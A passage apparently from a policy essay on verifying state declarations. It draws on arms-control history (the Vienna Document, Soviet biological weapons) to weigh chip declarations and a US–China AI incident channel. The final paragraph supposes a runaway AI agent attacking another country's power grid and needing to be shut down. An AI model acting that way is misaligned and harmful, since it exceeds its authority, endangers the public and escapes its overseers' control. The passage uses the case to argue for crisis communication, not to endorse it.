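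Even a false declaration creates evidence. Without the Vienna Document, Russia would have had no reason to keep announcing exercises of just under 13,000 troops, and outsiders would have had no official number to compare with the trains. From 1987, the Soviet Union's declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention left out its huge secret weapons programme. After a defector revealed the programme, American and British specialists toured four Soviet institutes in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up the institutes and restricted what the visitors could see, but the visitors still left convinced that the work was offensive, and Russia admitted it the following year.

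Both cases support the reply only in part. Outsiders learned of the Soviet programme from a defector, not from the returns. NATO knew that Russia was understating its exercises, but this didn't prevent the invasion of Ukraine. The European Leadership Network thinks governments treated such measures as useful only when relations were good, and seldom attached consequences to violations. Still, the false figures of February 2022 don't seem to have fooled the governments watching most closely, the United States and Britain, which warned publicly of an invasion for weeks.

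A weak measure does the most harm when the recipient stops gathering its own evidence, and the most good when the recipient can check the declaration against other sources. A declaration of chips would be worth having even from a state that was likely to lie, because satellite images and sales records could show that it was false. It is much harder to show that a state has left incidents unreported on the incident channel.

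But the channel can be useful even without full disclosure. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an emergency. If a runaway AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, the first country's government would have a strong interest in quickly denying that it had ordered the attack. A guilty government would say the same, so the victim would need evidence, such as the agent's logs or help shutting it down. A government that had ordered the attack would be much less willing to provide either.
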